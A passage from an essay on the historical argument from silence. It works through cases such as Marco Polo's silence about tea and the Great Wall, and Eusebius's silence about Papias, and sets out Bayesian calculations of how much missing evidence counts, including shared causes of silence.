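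The Wall is the weakest of Wood's examples. Jackson (1998), in *Marco Polo and his 'Travels'*, points out that the continuous structure tourists visit apparently dates from the sixteenth century. *The Great Wall and Footbinding*, a Pompeu Fabra University course text, explains that earlier dynasties had built walls of tamped earth, which rain wore down and local people dismantled for the material. The Jin dynasty, which ruled northern China before the Mongols, had built some frontier walls too, but the Mongols held the land on both sides and had no reason to maintain them. Someone arriving in the 1270s might have passed some crumbling banks of earth.

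Wood replied that fortifications much older than these walls still survive. In *Wall?*, a review for the London Review of Books, the historian T. H. Barrett compares this to arguing that because Stonehenge survives, anything substantial built since must survive too. A map carved in stone in 1137 does support Wood, since it clearly shows a long northern wall that somebody thought important enough to draw. But the map doesn't show what was left of the wall almost 140 years later, after the Mongols had conquered the region.

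More than a century before Wood, the Victorian clergyman Farrar had cited Polo's failure to mention the Great Wall as proof that arguments from silence are worthless. In *The Early Days of Christianity*, he listed it among cases where sources fail to mention something real. Both Farrar and Wood assumed there was a great wall for Polo to see.

Polo's silence about foot-binding is harder to dismiss. The usual reply is that only upper-class Chinese women had bound feet, that they rarely went out, and that Polo lived mostly among Mongols, who never took up the practice. Yet Odoric of Pordenone, a friar who visited China some decades later, does mention it, so a foreigner could learn of it. Barrett's explanation, which is possible but a guess, is that foot-binding may have declined during the Mongol conquest, when women needed to be able to move, and recovered by Odoric's time.

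A better reply is that Polo's book may not be silent. About 120 manuscripts survive, and many contain passages missing from the others. One, which came to light in Toledo in 1932, includes a remark that Chinese women take very small steps, though the explanation it gives is not foot-binding. Jackson argues that copyists cut what did not interest them, so tea might have appeared in a manuscript that no longer exists. That defence would excuse any omission, and it deserves much less weight for tea than for foot-binding, because nobody has found a manuscript that mentions tea.

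Rossabi argues in *Did Marco Polo Really Go To China?* that Polo doesn't mention tea or chopsticks because he had little contact with the Chinese and worked for the Mongols, who preferred other drinks and implements. This explains why Polo might not have drunk tea, but it explains less well why he never mentions the teahouses of Hangzhou, a city he describes at length.

Other travellers also left out important things about the places they visited. According to Barrett, Odoric mentioned foot-binding but nothing else on the main list of Polo's omissions, which includes tea, the Wall and Chinese writing, yet historians accept that he went to China. Rossabi adds that Ibn Battuta, a fourteenth-century Arab jurist, and Xuanzang, a seventh-century Buddhist pilgrim, both fail to mention important features of India. William of Rubruck, a friar who got only as far as Mongolia, did describe Chinese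 writing. But if someone who went to China could leave out tea, its absence from Polo's book is weak evidence that Polo didn't go.

The same kind of test works on the Chinese records. Giovanni de Marignolli, a papal envoy, came to the Mongol court in 1342 with a retinue of 32. *Marco Polo really did go to China, new study finds* (2012), a summary of research by the sinologist Hans Ulrich Vogel, reports that no Chinese source names Marignolli, his companions or the pope. The Chinese recorded only the horse he brought as a gift. If an ambassador could leave so little trace, we should not expect the records to mention a young Venetian in the khan's service. Stephen Haw, another of Polo's defenders, notes that Wood thought the dynasty's official history named Marignolli. If she had been right, Polo's absence would have been more suspicious.

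Vogel also found strong direct evidence for the journey. According to Chang's (2014) review of his book, Vogel compared Polo's account of 23 details about Chinese paper money with those of eight other non-Chinese medieval writers, and Polo gave the fullest description of every one. Polo also knew that people in Yunnan, in the south-west, used cowrie shells as money, and that the shells came from India. Most of the Chinese records that confirm such details were not publicly available in his day, so he could not have copied from them. Some scholars have suspected that he used a Persian guidebook, but Vogel argues that no such book exists. Polo exaggerated his own importance, as the story of the siege shows, but his accurate details about money and salt are much better evidence of where he had been than his silence about tea.

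### Was anyone prevented from writing, or hiding?

Unlike the authors discussed so far, some are not free to write, and people try to keep information from them. The theologian Peter Lampe thinks Roman writers say little about Christians in the first two centuries partly because ordinary Christians avoided revealing their religion to people who might denounce them. If so, Martial and Juvenal could have walked past Christians every day without knowing it.

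The people who control the records may also have something to hide. Writing about Morocco's 1999 truth commission on torture and secret detention, Wu and Livescu point out that a lack of records of torture does not show that prisoners escaped it, or even that some of the detentions never took place. The officials best placed to keep such records also had the most reason not to. The Moroccan government denied for years that its secret prison at Tazmamart existed, before releasing the survivors in 1991.

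A historian should therefore ask who could have punished the author for writing, and who benefited from the silence. If the answer to both is the government that ran the archive, the archive's silence is very weak evidence, and the historian should look for accounts from people outside that government's control, such as exiles, prisoners' families and foreign diplomats.

### Would a record have survived?

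Historians once relied on gaps in the surviving texts to infer what kind of trade had made the Phoenician port of Sidon rich. Then a customs account from Egypt came to light. It dates from the reign of the Persian king Xerxes, in the fifth century BCE, and records the registration and taxation of ships. Pierre Briant, a historian of the Persian empire, says the account overrides the earlier reasoning and is a reminder of the dangers of any argument from silence.

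The customs account survived by luck. A scribe had washed the ink off the papyrus and reused it for a copy of the story of Ahiqar. Modern scholars could read it only because the washing left traces of the ink. Ports must have produced accounts like this year after year, and almost all are gone.

Farrar repeats two more examples from the explorer Alexander von Humboldt. Barcelona's archives don't mention Columbus's triumphal entry into the city, and Portugal's don't mention Amerigo Vespucci's voyages. Farrar concludes that historians may set the argument from silence aside as "wholly unimportant", but the two cases should be judged separately. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 destroyed many of Portugal's records of overseas voyages, so papers about Vespucci could easily have burned. If Barcelona's clerks recorded other ceremonial entries from those years and those records survive, the lack of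 any record of Columbus's entry would be a reason to suspect that later writers exaggerated his welcome.

Physical evidence also survives from the past. Historical Apologetics' *The argument from silence* quotes Isaac Taylor, who observed that inscriptions, coins and buildings establish important facts that no ancient writer mentions. Before concluding anything from the silence of the texts, a historian should ask what physical traces the fact would have left.

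### Two silences that historians accept

In 46 BCE Cicero wrote the *Brutus*, a history of public speaking at Rome. Cato the Elder, a statesman of the previous century, is one of its most important figures. Cicero praises his speeches and says he has found and read more than 150 of them, but he mentions no work by Cato on the art of speaking. The classicist W. Martin Bloomer finds this silence convincing evidence that Cato wrote none, because Cicero would probably have cited such a work if he could.

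We can check this against Cicero's habits. In the same book, he mentions a treatise on speaking by another Roman, Marcus Antonius, and complains that it is thin. Quintilian, a later teacher, also knew the treatise, which is independent evidence that it existed. Since Cicero mentioned even a thin treatise by Antonius, he is unlikely to have left out one by Cato, whom he was promoting as a neglected master.

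Quintilian, however, says Cato was the first Roman, as far as he knew, to write anything on the subject. He may have meant the advice on speaking that Cato included in writings for his son. Cicero's silence is good evidence that he knew of no separate treatise by Cato, but it does not show that Cato wrote nothing about speaking.

The same author's silence can be weaker evidence in another kind of text. Cicero's speech in defence of Marcus Caelius does not mention that Caelius had been a quaestor, a junior magistrate. The historian Michael Alexander thinks several things could have kept Cicero from mentioning it. A history of oratory ought to include the important works on oratory, but a defence lawyer includes whatever will help win the case.

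The other example comes from the two Talmuds, which are collections of rabbinic law and discussion. Rabbis in Galilee completed the Jerusalem Talmud around 400 CE, and rabbis in Mesopotamia completed the Babylonian one a century or more later. Each refers to the other community, but neither mentions that its editors had the other Talmud. Louis Jacobs, a scholar of Judaism, writes that if they had, it is "inconceivable that they would not have mentioned this".

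The dates matter here, as they did for Zongze. The editors in Galilee could not have had a finished Babylonian Talmud, so their silence about it needs no explanation. The later Babylonian editors could have had the Jerusalem Talmud, but they do not mention it. They often quote teachings that travellers brought from the land of Israel, and say where they came from. If they cared about a traveller's report of a single ruling, they would surely have cared about a whole book of them. Most scholars accept that the two works were compiled independently. However, Alyssa Gray has argued, from similarities in structure, that the Babylonian editors did know one part of the Jerusalem Talmud. If Gray is right, they used it without saying so, which is the main way this argument could fail.

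Cicero and the Babylonian editors were writing about the subject on which they are silent, whereas Zongze's biographers were not writing about monastic rules and Pliny was not writing about Pompeii. Cicero and the editors also recorded smaller things of the same kind. From their silences, historians draw modest conclusions about what Cicero and the editors had in front of them. It would take a far stronger argument to conclude from the Babylonian Talmud that the Jerusalem Talmud did not exist, and that conclusion would be false.

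### A checklist

1. Read the source for the fact itself, under any name, and compare the manuscripts if they differ. Check that the author wrote after the supposed event, and ask whether another kind of source would be a more natural place to find it.
2. Ask how the author would have known. Find out where they lived and whom they talked to, and how large or visible the thing was at the time.
3. Ask whether the author would have thought it worth including in this text, for these readers. Describe the thing as it was then, without what it later became.
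4. Ask whether anyone could have stopped the author from writing, or had a reason to hide the fact.
5. Ask whether a record would have survived, and whether anyone has looked for it. This matters most when the claim is that no source at all mentions something.
6. Test the author's habits. Choose facts of the same kind that we know from elsewhere and see whether the author records them, as Lightfoot did with Eusebius. If too little of the author's work survives, use similar authors, as Barrett did with Odoric.

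The sixth check is the most useful because it replaces a guess about what an author would have written with a count of what the author did write. Choosing the test facts before looking up the results works best, because a historian could otherwise easily remember Odoric, who left out tea, and forget William of Rubruck, who noticed the writing.

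## Calculating how much a silence counts

These checks can show that a silence is fairly strong or fairly weak evidence, but they don't put a figure on it. In 2014 Timothy McGrew published a method that does, and Milstead explains it and applies it to Cassels's argument about Papias. The method uses three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, that they would have recorded it if they noticed it, and that, if they recorded it, the record would have survived and historians would know of it today. These are the knowledge, expected-mention and survival conditions, expressed as probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

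### From three probabilities to one

Suppose that 2,000 medieval towns each had a chronicler, that 1,000 of the towns once had a great fire, and that each of McGrew's three probabilities is 0.9. The chroniclers then hear of the fire in 900 of the burned towns and write it down in 810, and 729 of those entries survive. That leaves 271 burned towns whose chronicles have no record of a fire. The chronicles of the 1,000 towns that never burned have no record of one either. So a historian who finds no fire in a town's chronicle has one of 1,271 such chronicles, and 1,000 of those come from towns that never burned. The
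 probability that the town had no fire has risen from 50 per cent to about 79 per cent.

This is less than one might expect when every step was 90 per cent likely. If each probability is 0.67, only 301 of the burned towns have a surviving entry and 699 don't. The probability that there was no fire then rises from 50 per cent to just 59 per cent. Silence is therefore very weak evidence that there was no fire, even when an author would probably have noticed one and written it down, and the record would probably have survived.

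To do this for any case, write H for the hypothesis that the event happened and E for our having a record of it. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of H once we know there is no record:

P(H | no E) = P(no E | H) × P(H) / P(no E)

The upright bar means "given". The same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the second equation by the first removes P(no E), which is the same in both, and leaves the odds form of the theorem:

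P(not H | no E) / P(H | no E) = [P(not H) / P(H)] × [P(no E | not H) / P(no E | H)]

The left side is the odds against the event after the silence. The first bracket is the odds against it beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio of the silence. In the example with factors of 0.9, the odds beforehand are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 1 divided by 0.271, or about 3.7. Odds of 3.7 to 1 against the event equal a 79 per cent probability that it did not happen.

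The difficult number is P(no E | H), the probability of silence if the event did happen. It equals 1 minus P(E | H), and McGrew's three questions put a minimum on P(E | H):

P(E | H) ≥ P(noticed | H) × P(recorded | H, noticed) × P(survived and known to us | H, noticed, recorded)

Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so the second factor must describe chroniclers who had heard of the fire, rather than chroniclers in general. This is why we can multiply the factors even though the steps influence one another. For example, a chronicler who lived next door to the fire was more likely both to hear of it and to write about it.

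The table starts from even odds and assumes that silence is certain if nothing happened.

| Each of the three factors | Probability of a record if the event happened | Probability that it didn't happen, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 0.67 | 0.30 | 59% |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 67% |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 79% |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 88% |
| 0.98 | 0.94 | 94% |

To reach 95 per cent, each factor has to be slightly above 0.98. One weak factor is enough to keep the result well below that. If the chronicler was certain to hear of the fire and the chronicle has survived complete, but there was only an even chance that the chronicler would write about fires, the result is 67 per cent.

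The weak factor is often the middle one, and vague wording can hide this. Peter Kirby argued that Jesus's tomb was not empty, because no independent source outside the four gospels mentions the empty tomb before Justin Martyr in the mid-second century. Kirby wrote that if the earlier Christian writers knew the story, "there is some reason to think" that one of them would have mentioned it. Secular Frontier's *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* objects that this states the premise Kirby needs without supporting it. The writers may have seen no need to repeat what the gospels already reported. "Some reason" could mean a probability of 0.1 or of 0.6. Even if all the writers knew the story and their works survived, 0.1 would raise the probability that the tomb was not empty from 50 to only 53 per cent, while 0.6 would raise it to 71 per cent.

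H can be an event, the existence of a document, or the existence of a counterargument that nobody seems to have published.

### Why the product is only a lower bound

McGrew's formula uses a "greater than or equal to" sign because the product covers only one way for a record to reach us, in which the chronicler noticed the fire and recorded it, and the entry survived. The entry may instead have been lost with the rest of the archive while a visiting merchant's letter about the fire survived. Or a later copyist may have added the fire to a chronicle whose author never heard of it.

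The true probability of a record is therefore at least as high as the product, so the silence counts for at least as much as calculated. Suppose that letters or tax rolls mention the fire in 71 of the 271 burned towns with silent chronicles. A historian who has searched all those papers for one town and found nothing can exclude those 71 towns. That leaves 200 burned towns with silent chronicles and 1,000 unburned towns, which raises the probability that there was no fire from 79 to 83 per cent. The probability stays at 79 per cent for a historian who has read only the chronicle. For that historian, E means an entry in this one book, and there are few ways for an entry to get there without the chronicler.

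The other simplification makes a silence look like stronger evidence than it is. People sometimes record things that never happened, and the table leaves this out. If 2 per cent of the unburned towns have a chronicle that reports an imaginary fire, 980 of them are silent rather than 1,000, and the 79 per cent becomes 78. The correction can be larger for stories people like to invent, such as a saint's miracles. If writers would have invented the miracle 30 per cent of the time, three factors of 0.9 give only 72 per cent, because silence was less certain even if no miracle happened.

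### When somebody does report the event

In many disputes one source reports an event and another is silent, so the historian doesn't start from even odds. Suppose later accounts of Columbus's triumphal entry into Barcelona persuade a historian that it is 90 per cent likely to have happened. The historian then learns that the city's archives don't mention it. If McGrew's three factors are all 0.9, the probability that there was no such entry rises from 10 per cent to 29 per cent, so the entry still probably took place. If they are all 0.67, the probability rises only to 14 per cent.

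The silence would make the entry less likely than not only if each factor were above 0.96. If the accounts made the entry 99 per cent likely at the start, each factor would have to be above 0.996. This supports much of the older advice to prefer testimony to silence. Isaac Taylor, quoted by Historical Apologetics, wrote that we are "by no means justified" in rejecting a report merely because the confirmation we expected is missing.

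The American theologian Augustus Hopkins Strong turned this advice into a general rule. In another passage on Historical Apologetics, he writes that even slight testimony, if nobody contradicts it, "outweighs a very great amount of testimony that is merely negative". Whether it does depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose a gossip had a 90 per cent chance of reporting the triumphal entry if it happened, and a 10 per cent chance if it didn't. The gossip's report multiplies the odds in favour of the entry by 9. Now suppose a city clerk was 97 per cent likely to leave us a record of any such entry, and never invented one. The clerk's silence multiplies the odds against the entry by about 33. If the odds started even and the two sources are independent, a historian should be about 79 per cent sure that there was no triumphal entry. Strong's rule therefore works when the silent witness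 could easily have missed the event, but not when that witness is much more reliable than the one who spoke.

### Cassels and the silence of Eusebius

Cassels wrote *Supernatural Religion* in the 1870s, long after Papias's book was lost, so he relied on two silences at once. Lightfoot complained that this went well beyond the usual argument from silence, because Cassels was inferring what one man knew from what someone else failed to say about that man's writings.

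Papias was a bishop and would have known which books Christians treated as authoritative. Cassels therefore reasoned that if Papias did not know the gospels of Luke and John, either nobody had written them yet or the church did not yet recognise them. Here H is the hypothesis that Christians already accepted both gospels in Papias's day. Milstead uses six factors instead of three because a record of this would have had to pass through two authors to reach us. Papias had to notice that the gospels were authoritative, write something that showed it, and have his book reach Eusebius. Eusebius then had to notice what Papias had written, report it, and have his report reach us.

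Cassels was sure that Eusebius would have reported it. Lightfoot tested this claim in 1875, and his finds in Clement, Theophilus and Irenaeus were only half of the test. He also looked at Ignatius, Polycarp and Justin Martyr. Eusebius comments on each writer's use of scripture, and we can compare his comments with the works themselves:

- Ignatius holds up Paul as an example and echoes his letters. Eusebius mentions only a saying of Jesus that he could not trace.
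- Polycarp names Paul and quotes from many of his letters. Eusebius mentions only the quotations from Peter's first letter.
- Justin quotes a great deal of gospel material. Eusebius mentions only that he referred to the Book of Revelation.

Eusebius's treatment of Irenaeus is the most striking example. He mentioned a single unattributed quotation from the *Shepherd of Hermas*, a popular book that never became part of the New Testament, but did not mention more than two hundred quotations from Paul. Lightfoot also showed that if Ignatius's letters had disappeared, Cassels's method would have made him look like a Christian who kept Jewish law and rejected Paul. In the letters that survive, Ignatius denounces such people at length.

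Lightfoot's explanation that Eusebius noted the use of disputed books and ignored the use of accepted ones has an exception. Nobody disputed the first letters of John and Peter, yet Eusebius reports that Papias used both, while not mentioning any use of John's gospel. Lightfoot answered that Eusebius tracked the short letters by authors other than Paul as a group, because some of them were disputed. Polycarp's case supports this answer, even though it looks like a rule made to fit the facts. Eusebius mentions Polycarp's use of Peter's letter but not his use of Paul's, although we can see that Polycarp used both.

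Eusebius did pass on stories about the accepted books, including what Papias said about the origins of Matthew and Mark. His silence is therefore somewhat better evidence that Papias told no story about the origins of Luke or John. But even this evidence isn't conclusive, because Eusebius left out Irenaeus's claim that John wrote his gospel to answer a heretic called Cerinthus.

Irenaeus is the only one of Lightfoot's six writers whom these comments show to have known the gospels, because Eusebius repeats his account of how they were written. As a crude estimate, then, Eusebius would have reported such knowledge one time in six, which is far below certainty.

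Milstead reaches a similar figure and estimates the other five factors as well:

| Factor | Range | Value in the final calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Papias would have noticed | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Papias would have recorded it | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Papias's record would have reached Eusebius | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |
| Eusebius would have noticed | 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Eusebius would have recorded it | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
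| Eusebius's record would have reached us | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The figures for noticing are high because Papias lived near Ephesus, where John's gospel was supposed to have come from, and Eusebius worked in the greatest Christian library of late antiquity. The figure for what Papias would have recorded is low because he was collecting sayings of Jesus that older Christians had passed on by word of mouth, not written accounts.

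Milstead's final calculation favours Cassels by using the highest value in every range, but the product is still only 0.036. Eusebius's silence then raises the probability that the church had not yet accepted the two gospels from an assumed 50 per cent to 50.9 per cent, or to 50.02 per cent with the lowest value in every range.

The last factor is too low, though. Milstead takes an estimate that about 2.5 per cent of ancient Greek documents survive and multiplies it by ten to be generous. But Cassels was arguing from the silence of Eusebius's history, which does survive. If Eusebius had included a remark about Papias and John, we would almost certainly have it today, so the factor should be close to 1, which makes the result 54 per cent.

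The figure for Papias may also be too low, since he commented on Matthew and Mark and evidently had some interest in written gospels. Doubling it to 0.8 gives a result of 58 per cent. Cassels's argument is therefore somewhat better than Milstead makes it look, but it still falls far short of showing that anything is "certain".

Milstead also gives two simpler examples, in which all six factors are equal. Six factors of 0.95 raise the probability that H is false from 0.5 to "almost" 0.79, while six factors of 0.6 raise it only to about 0.507. If silence were certain when H is false, the second figure would be 0.512. Six factors of 0.6 multiply to 0.047, so the probability of silence if H is true is 0.953, and 1 divided by 1.953 is 0.512. The figure of 0.507 requires a probability of silence of about 0.98 if H is false. Using 0.98 also changes the first result from 0.791 to 0.787, which fits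 "almost" 0.79. Milstead says in a note that this probability is "quite close to 1", and seems to have allowed about a 2 per cent chance of a false record. This makes little difference here, but anyone reproducing the figures will need to know it.

The choice of alternative matters much more than this 2 per cent. If nobody had yet written John's gospel, Papias could not have used it, and silence is nearly certain. If the gospel existed but the church was still arguing about it, there might be a 90 per cent chance that Eusebius would have reported Papias's use of it, because he had promised to report every use of a disputed book. With the last factor corrected to 1 and the others unchanged, the probability of silence is then 0.68 if the gospel was disputed and 0.86 if everyone accepted it. A historian who began with even odds between the two should end up 56 per cent confident that everyone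 accepted it. Lightfoot was therefore right that the silence counts in favour of John's gospel, but Papias alone provides very little support. Lightfoot relied on Eusebius's silence about many early writers, and how much such silences strengthen the case together depends on whether they have a common cause.

### When missing evidence is weak and when it is strong

Eusebius's silence is weak evidence because he was unlikely to speak in any case. The philosopher Elliott Sober made the same point about fossils in 2009. Suppose an expedition looks for the fossil of an animal intermediate between two species, which would suggest that they had a common ancestor, and finds nothing. Strevens (2008) reports in *Objective Evidence and Absence* that Sober counts this as evidence against a common ancestor, but usually very weak evidence. Sober therefore thinks the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence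 of absence" should be taken to mean that such evidence typically doesn't count for much.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose the expedition has a 1 per cent chance of finding such a fossil if the species share an ancestor, and a 0.1 per cent chance if they don't. Finding one multiplies the odds of a shared ancestor by ten. Finding nothing has a probability of 99 per cent if they share an ancestor and 99.9 per cent if they don't, so it raises the probability of separate ancestors only from 50 per cent to about 50.2 per cent.

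The test Stephens applies to the bear tracks settles only whether missing evidence counts against a hypothesis at all. Stephens notes that it does not measure how much the missing evidence counts, or determine what to believe once we have considered all the other evidence.

Medical trials show how widely the strength of an argument from silence can vary. Stephens warns against treating a badly designed trial that finds no difference between a drug and a placebo as evidence that there is none. The important number is the trial's power, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size if the drug had one. Suppose a trial has a power of 80 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect that isn't there. If it finds nothing, a 50 per cent probability that the drug has no such effect rises to 83 per cent. If the trial is so small that its power is only 20 per cent, the same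 result raises that probability to just 54 per cent. Power plays the same part as McGrew's product does for a chronicle, but researchers can calculate it before the trial begins.

### When nobody knows the numbers

Historians usually can't calculate their probabilities in advance, as Lange and Duncan objected. Milstead replies that a historian doesn't need exact numbers, only the highest and lowest that are reasonable. In Cassels's argument, for example, nobody knows the probability that Papias would have referred to John's gospel. But the result is below 60 per cent even after both corrections in Cassels's favour, so more precise inputs would not make the argument succeed.

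A historian can also work backwards, by finding how high a probability would have to be for the conclusion to hold and asking whether anybody could believe it. Suppose Papias and Eusebius were each 95 per cent likely to notice the fact, and every record survived. For Cassels to be even 75 per cent sure of his conclusion, each man would still have to be about 86 per cent likely to record what he noticed. Lightfoot's test makes that figure very hard to defend for Eusebius. If both were certain to record it, Cassels could still be only 91 per cent sure, because either of them might not have noticed.

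The same method applies to Marco Polo's failure to mention tea. To move from even odds to 90 per cent confidence that Polo never reached China, someone has to believe there was at least an 89 per cent probability that a real traveller would have mentioned tea in such a book. That is hard to believe, because Odoric went to China and didn't mention it either. The starting odds should also not be even, because Polo's accurate account of Chinese money is strong evidence that he went. If that evidence makes the journey 95 per cent likely, the required probability rises to more than 99 per cent.

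But ranges don't help if they are too wide. For Paul's letters, the hypothesis is that Paul knew the stories about Jesus's life. The letters survive, so the result depends almost entirely on how likely he was to use the stories if he knew them. Suppose one specialist puts this probability at 0.1 and another at 0.95. Starting from even odds, the first should be 53 per cent sure that Paul didn't know the stories, and the second 95 per cent sure. The calculation is useful for showing them what they disagree about, but it gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

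Ranges are also much more useful for showing that a silence is weak evidence than for showing that it is strong. If the probability of a record is between 0.1 and 0.3, the likelihood ratio of the silence is between 1.1 and 1.4, which is weak evidence either way. If the probability is between 0.9 and 0.99, the ratio is between 10 and 100. A strong argument from silence depends on that difference, but few people can tell by judgement alone whether an ancient author was 90 or 99 per cent likely to mention something.

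Counting can help, but it takes many cases. A common rule of thumb, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, is to add one success and one failure to the count. If an author recorded all ten of the test facts that a historian chose, the estimate for the next one is 11 out of 12, or 92 per cent. An estimate of 98 per cent would require 48 out of 48. A register of provinces or students may allow a test that large, but the work of most ancient authors doesn't.

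Strevens adds that even if everyone agrees that failing to find a fossil counts against the animal's existence, the size of the effect depends on where the animal lived, how often its bones turned to stone, and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists will disagree about these things. He argues that agreement about the direction of the effect is "worthless" without some agreement about its size, because nobody can tell whether the animal never existed or the expedition didn't look hard enough. But if the expedition finds a fossil, everyone agrees that the animal existed, however likely they had thought that was.

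"Worthless" is too strong, because scientists who all put the chance of finding the fossil below 10 per cent can usefully agree that an empty-handed expedition means very little. Strevens also accepts that the view may go too far, because it implies that a failed search can be scientific evidence against something only if the searchers looked everywhere. But the view describes Paul's case well.

A silence can be useful even when nobody can say how much it counts. Brewer notes in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* that scientists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even though they did not much expect to find any. Brewer thinks they are justified because the gap gives them a framework for investigating the other assumptions behind their hypothesis. A historian could do the same with Barcelona's archives. However much the missing entry counts as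 evidence against Columbus's welcome, it is a good reason to find out what the clerks normally recorded when a famous visitor came to the city.

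## Silences with a motive or a shared cause

Eusebius's silence about Papias raised the probability that the church had already accepted John's gospel to only 56 per cent, but he is equally silent about other early writers. Suppose there were ten such silences, each with the same likelihood ratio as the one about Papias, about 1.27. If they are independent, we can multiply the ratios, which gives about 10.7 and raises the probability to 91 per cent.

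The ten silences are not fully independent, because they all come from Eusebius. If he broke his promise to note every use of a disputed book, perhaps because he read in a hurry, he could have missed references in every writer. If there is a one-in-five chance that he noted uses of disputed books no more often than uses of accepted ones, the combined ratio falls to 3.6 and the probability to 78 per cent. Even a thousand more silent writers could not raise the ratio above 5.

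One in five may be too pessimistic, since Eusebius did note that Justin and Irenaeus used disputed books. But anyone who adds up silences has to make a similar estimate.

### How one cause can silence everybody

A simpler example shows where the ceiling comes from. Suppose letters survive from ten people who were in Barcelona at the time of Columbus's supposed triumphal entry. If the entry happened, each person had a 0.2 probability of leaving us a mention of it, which could be the product of McGrew's three factors. One silent letter is very weak evidence. But if the ten people wrote independently, the probability that none of them mentions a real entry is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. If there was no entry, they are certain to be silent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 9, which raises the probability that there was no entry to 90 per cent if it started at 50.

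Now suppose that all ten letters come from one printed collection, and that there is an even chance that its editor cut every description of a court ceremony. In 1,000 cases where the entry happened, the editor would have cut it in 500. In about 54 of the other 500, all ten writers would have left it out by chance. No letter would therefore mention the entry in 554 of the 1,000 cases, and the ratio falls to 1.8. More letters from the same collection can reduce the 54 but not the 500, so the ratio cannot exceed 2, and the probability that there was no entry cannot exceed 67 per cent.

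In general, let c be the probability that a shared cause silenced everyone if the fact is real, and m the probability that each of n sources would otherwise have mentioned it. The likelihood ratio of their joint silence is

1 / [c + (1 − c)(1 − m)ⁿ]

and its ceiling is 1/c. The table gives the ratio when m is 0.2.

| Silent letters | Independent | 10% chance of a shared cause | 50% chance of a shared cause |
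|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 87 | 9.1 | 1.98 |
| 50 | 70,000 | 10 | 2 |

A shared cause for silence hardly matters with one letter, but with fifty, even a 10 per cent chance of a shared cause reduces the ratio from 70,000 to 10. The same would be true of a thousand AI researchers who might all have the same reason for not speaking, so finding out whether they do is much more useful than counting more of them.

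The silence also makes the shared cause more likely. If the entry happened and none of the ten letters mentions it, the probability that the editor cut references to it rises from 50 to 90 per cent. An eleventh letter from the collection that didn't mention the entry would then multiply the odds against it by only 1.02, compared with 1.25 for an independent letter.

A witness the editor could not have affected would be far better evidence. Suppose an ambassador's report survives in a foreign archive and does not mention the entry, though the ambassador was 80 per cent likely to mention a real one. That silence multiplies the odds by 5 and brings the combined ratio back to 9. Finding another court ceremony in the printed letters would also help, because it would show that the editor did not cut every ceremony.

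A shared cause can be unintentional. Zongze's later biographers mostly repeated the first one, so their silence about his code adds little to the first biographer's. Deliberate concealment is harder to estimate, because c is the probability of a shared cause *if the fact is real*. Moroccan officials had to keep quiet about the prison at Tazmamart only because it existed. Someone who estimated c from how often governments hide things in general would have put it too low.

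### When nobody knows how often people mention such things

The letters were easy to analyse because we assumed that each writer had a probability of 0.2 of mentioning the entry, but usually nobody knows this figure. Suppose that all the writers share one rate of mention, set by the customs of letter-writing, and that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. If the entry happened, Laplace's rule of adding one success and one failure to the count gives a probability of silence of 1/2 for the first letter, 2/3 for the second, 3/4 for the third, and so on. When we multiply these, most terms cancel, and the probability that all n letters are silent is 1/(n + 1).

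Ten silences therefore have a likelihood ratio of 11, and twenty have a ratio of 21. If we had known that the rate was exactly one half, the ratios would have been 1,024 and about a million. The ratio grows much more slowly when the rate is unknown, because every silence is also a reason to think that people rarely mentioned such things. It can still grow without limit, unless there is a real chance that the rate is exactly zero, as it would be if the editor had cut every ceremony.

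Children learning to speak face the same problem. English speakers say "She told him the story" but hardly ever "She explained him the story". Few children hear anyone say that the second sentence is wrong, so they have to learn this largely from its absence. But a grammatical sentence may also be missing, because people seldom need to say it or because they prefer an alternative, such as "She explained the story to him". Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, works out how much the absence should count.

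In Zhao's main example, speakers would use an expression on 20 per cent of occasions, on average, if the language allowed it. A learner observes sixteen occasions and never hears it. The sixteen may all come from one setting, such as a single speaker, or from several. Converted into likelihood ratios, Zhao's results are:

| What the learner knows about the rate | One setting | Four settings | Sixteen settings |
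|---|---|---|---|
| It is 20% everywhere | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Each setting has its own unknown rate | 4.3 | 14 | 36 |
| Each setting has its own unknown rate, and the average rate is also unknown | 2.6 | 4 | 5 |

One speaker's dislike of an expression can explain all sixteen of that speaker's omissions, whereas sixteen speakers who each omitted it once would all have to dislike it. So one letter from each of sixteen writers gives a historian better evidence than sixteen letters from one writer. The bottom row is probably closest to most historical cases, because writers of the same period share customs that we can only guess at. The ratio in that row is only 5, even with sixteen different writers.

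Zhao also calculates what happens when the learner already knows how often speakers use related expressions. Suppose a learner is 80 per cent confident that an expression is allowed, and then doesn't hear it on sixteen occasions, four in each of four settings. If related expressions never came up on twelve earlier occasions, confidence falls only to 70 per cent. It falls to 27 per cent if they came up three times and to 4 per cent if they came up six times. Historians test an author's habits for the same reason. An author's silence about one fire means far more if the author recorded half of the other fires we know about than if the author recorded none of them.

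A claim that starts out more probable than another can become less probable after the same number of silences. Suppose one expression is 90 per cent likely to be allowed, and people would use it on 30 per cent of occasions if it were. Another is 60 per cent likely to be allowed, but people would use it on only 4 per cent of occasions if it were. After six occasions on which people use neither, the probability that the first is allowed falls to 51 per cent, while the probability for the second falls only to 54 per cent.

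A record of what people said does not show how often they had a reason to say it. If a subject comes up on 35 per cent of occasions and speakers then use a particular expression 60 per cent of the time, the expression occurs on 21 per cent of occasions. It would occur just as often if the subject came up on 70 per cent of occasions and speakers used the expression 30 per cent of the time. More data of the same sort cannot distinguish between these cases. Someone who wants to know whether Cicero avoided a topic therefore has to count the passages in which it would have been relevant, as well as those in which he mentions it.

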